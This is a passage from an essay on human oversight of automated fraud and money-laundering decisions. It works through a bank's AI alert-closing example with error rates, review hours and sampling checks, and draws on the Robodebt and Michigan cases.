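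An official who saw only the averaged wages would probably have approved the accusation, but asking the employer for weekly pay records would have revealed the mistake. The agency could also have found the problem by properly investigating just ten findings, because at a 93% error rate, about nine would have been wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake. The government spread people's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, then demanded repayment of benefits if the averages didn't match what people had reported. In 2020, it agreed to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. The arithmetic was correct, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't have helped. Human checks mattered too. Staff had previously been more likely to ask employers for wage records, but the scheme left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

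### A worked alert queue

Suppose a US bank receives 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month, of which 500 should lead to a SAR. Its AI has a miss rate of 4% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so it proposes closing 7,620 alerts and sends 2,380 to investigators:

| | AI proposes closing | AI sends to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Should lead to a SAR | 20 | 480 |
| Harmless | 7,600 | 1,900 |

The bank has checked that no law or supervisor requires a person to approve these closures. Analysts currently review each one for 15 minutes, which takes 1,905 hours a month. In tests with seeded errors, analysts caught 30% of the wrong closures, which implies that they catch 6 of the 20 each month. At $60 an hour, the bank pays about $19,000 for each wrong closure they catch, not counting the cost of the harmless alerts they reopen.

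Approval may still be worthwhile, because a missed launderer might do more than $19,000 of harm. But the bank may be able to make better use of the hours it spends on approval. Suppose the AI has matched the payments in 5,000 of the closures to a specific explanation in the bank's own records, such as a salary from a known employer, and only 2 of these closures are wrong. The other 2,620 closures contain the remaining 18 errors.

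The bank could let the AI close the 5,000 alone and give analysts 30 minutes for each of the others. If the extra time raised the analysts' catch rate to 60%, they would catch about 11 of the 18 errors. The bank could also have investigators spend two hours on each of 150 randomly chosen closures from the 5,000.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Suspicious alerts left closed |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every closure | 1,905 | 14 |
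| The AI closes all 7,620 alone | 0 | 20 |
| The AI closes 5,000; people review the rest for longer and check a sample | 1,610 | 9 |

The third arrangement takes less time, but it catches more suspicious alerts only if longer reviews raise the catch rate. If the rate stayed at 30%, about 15 suspicious alerts would remain closed. The bank could then go back to 15-minute reviews, which would give the same result in only 955 hours.

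Before releasing the 5,000, the bank should test the rule on past alerts, much as Cho and Sun tested their release rules. To show that fewer than 0.2% of these closures are wrong, it could check about 3,150 closures and allow no more than two errors. An AI that was wrong in 2 of every 5,000 would pass nearly nine times in ten. Using alerts that investigators have already worked through would make the test much less work, but the results would then include any mistakes the investigators made.

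The monthly sample mainly detects sudden drops in accuracy. At 2 errors in 5,000, a sample of 150 would contain an error only about once every 17 months, but if the error rate rose to 2%, the first month's sample would have a 95% chance of containing one. To detect smaller changes, the bank should also run known laundering cases through the AI each month. If the AI fails on them, or if a serious missed case comes to light, analysts should return to approving that kind of closure.

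Investigators would still handle the 2,380 alerts that the AI passed on. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes, so 480 reports would take 200 to 2,520 hours. The bank could save some of this time by having the AI draft the reports. After checking with its own supervisor, the bank might also file simple structuring reports automatically, with safeguards like those the OCC accepted.

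The bank should not let the AI freeze accounts, because 1,900 of the 2,380 alerts, or 80%, are harmless. A short hold on a suspicious payment is easier to justify, as long as someone contacts the customer quickly.

### Should people keep only the accusations?

This arrangement lets the AI close many alerts without human approval but leaves accusations to people. The case for it is strongest where an accusation would deprive someone of money they need. A wrongly accused customer may miss a rent payment before the bank corrects its mistake, whereas a bank that wrongly closes an alert has other chances to detect a launderer. Accusations are also rarer than closures, so people can spend more time on each one.

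But closing an alert can also do serious harm. The customer may be a pensioner sending their savings to a fraudster, and an investigation might have stopped the next payment. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN linked about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity to digital investment scams in reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025. Victims can't appeal against a closure they never hear about, while a customer whose account the bank has frozen will usually complain. From this point of view, closures need checking more than accusations do.

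Criminals can also adapt. If a gang learns that the AI closes alerts when a payment matches an invoice, it can forge invoices. The error rate measured on past alerts would then be too low, because criminals had no reason to forge invoices to fool the AI at the time. The AI should therefore rely on facts that a customer can't easily fake, and the bank should keep its exact rule for closing alerts confidential.

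These objections are good reasons to investigate a sample of closures thoroughly, but not to have people glance at all of them. In the worked example, analysts who had to approve every closure still missed 14 of the 20 errors. The bank can protect victims better by spending the same hours on fewer alerts, provided managers don't cut those hours.

Having people make accusations helps only if they investigate. Michigan's agency made many false accusations even when a person was involved. Before a bank closes an account or an agency demands money back, the person deciding should examine the original records, ask the customer or claimant for an explanation, and make sure the request has reached them. Failing to reply should not count as proof of fraud.
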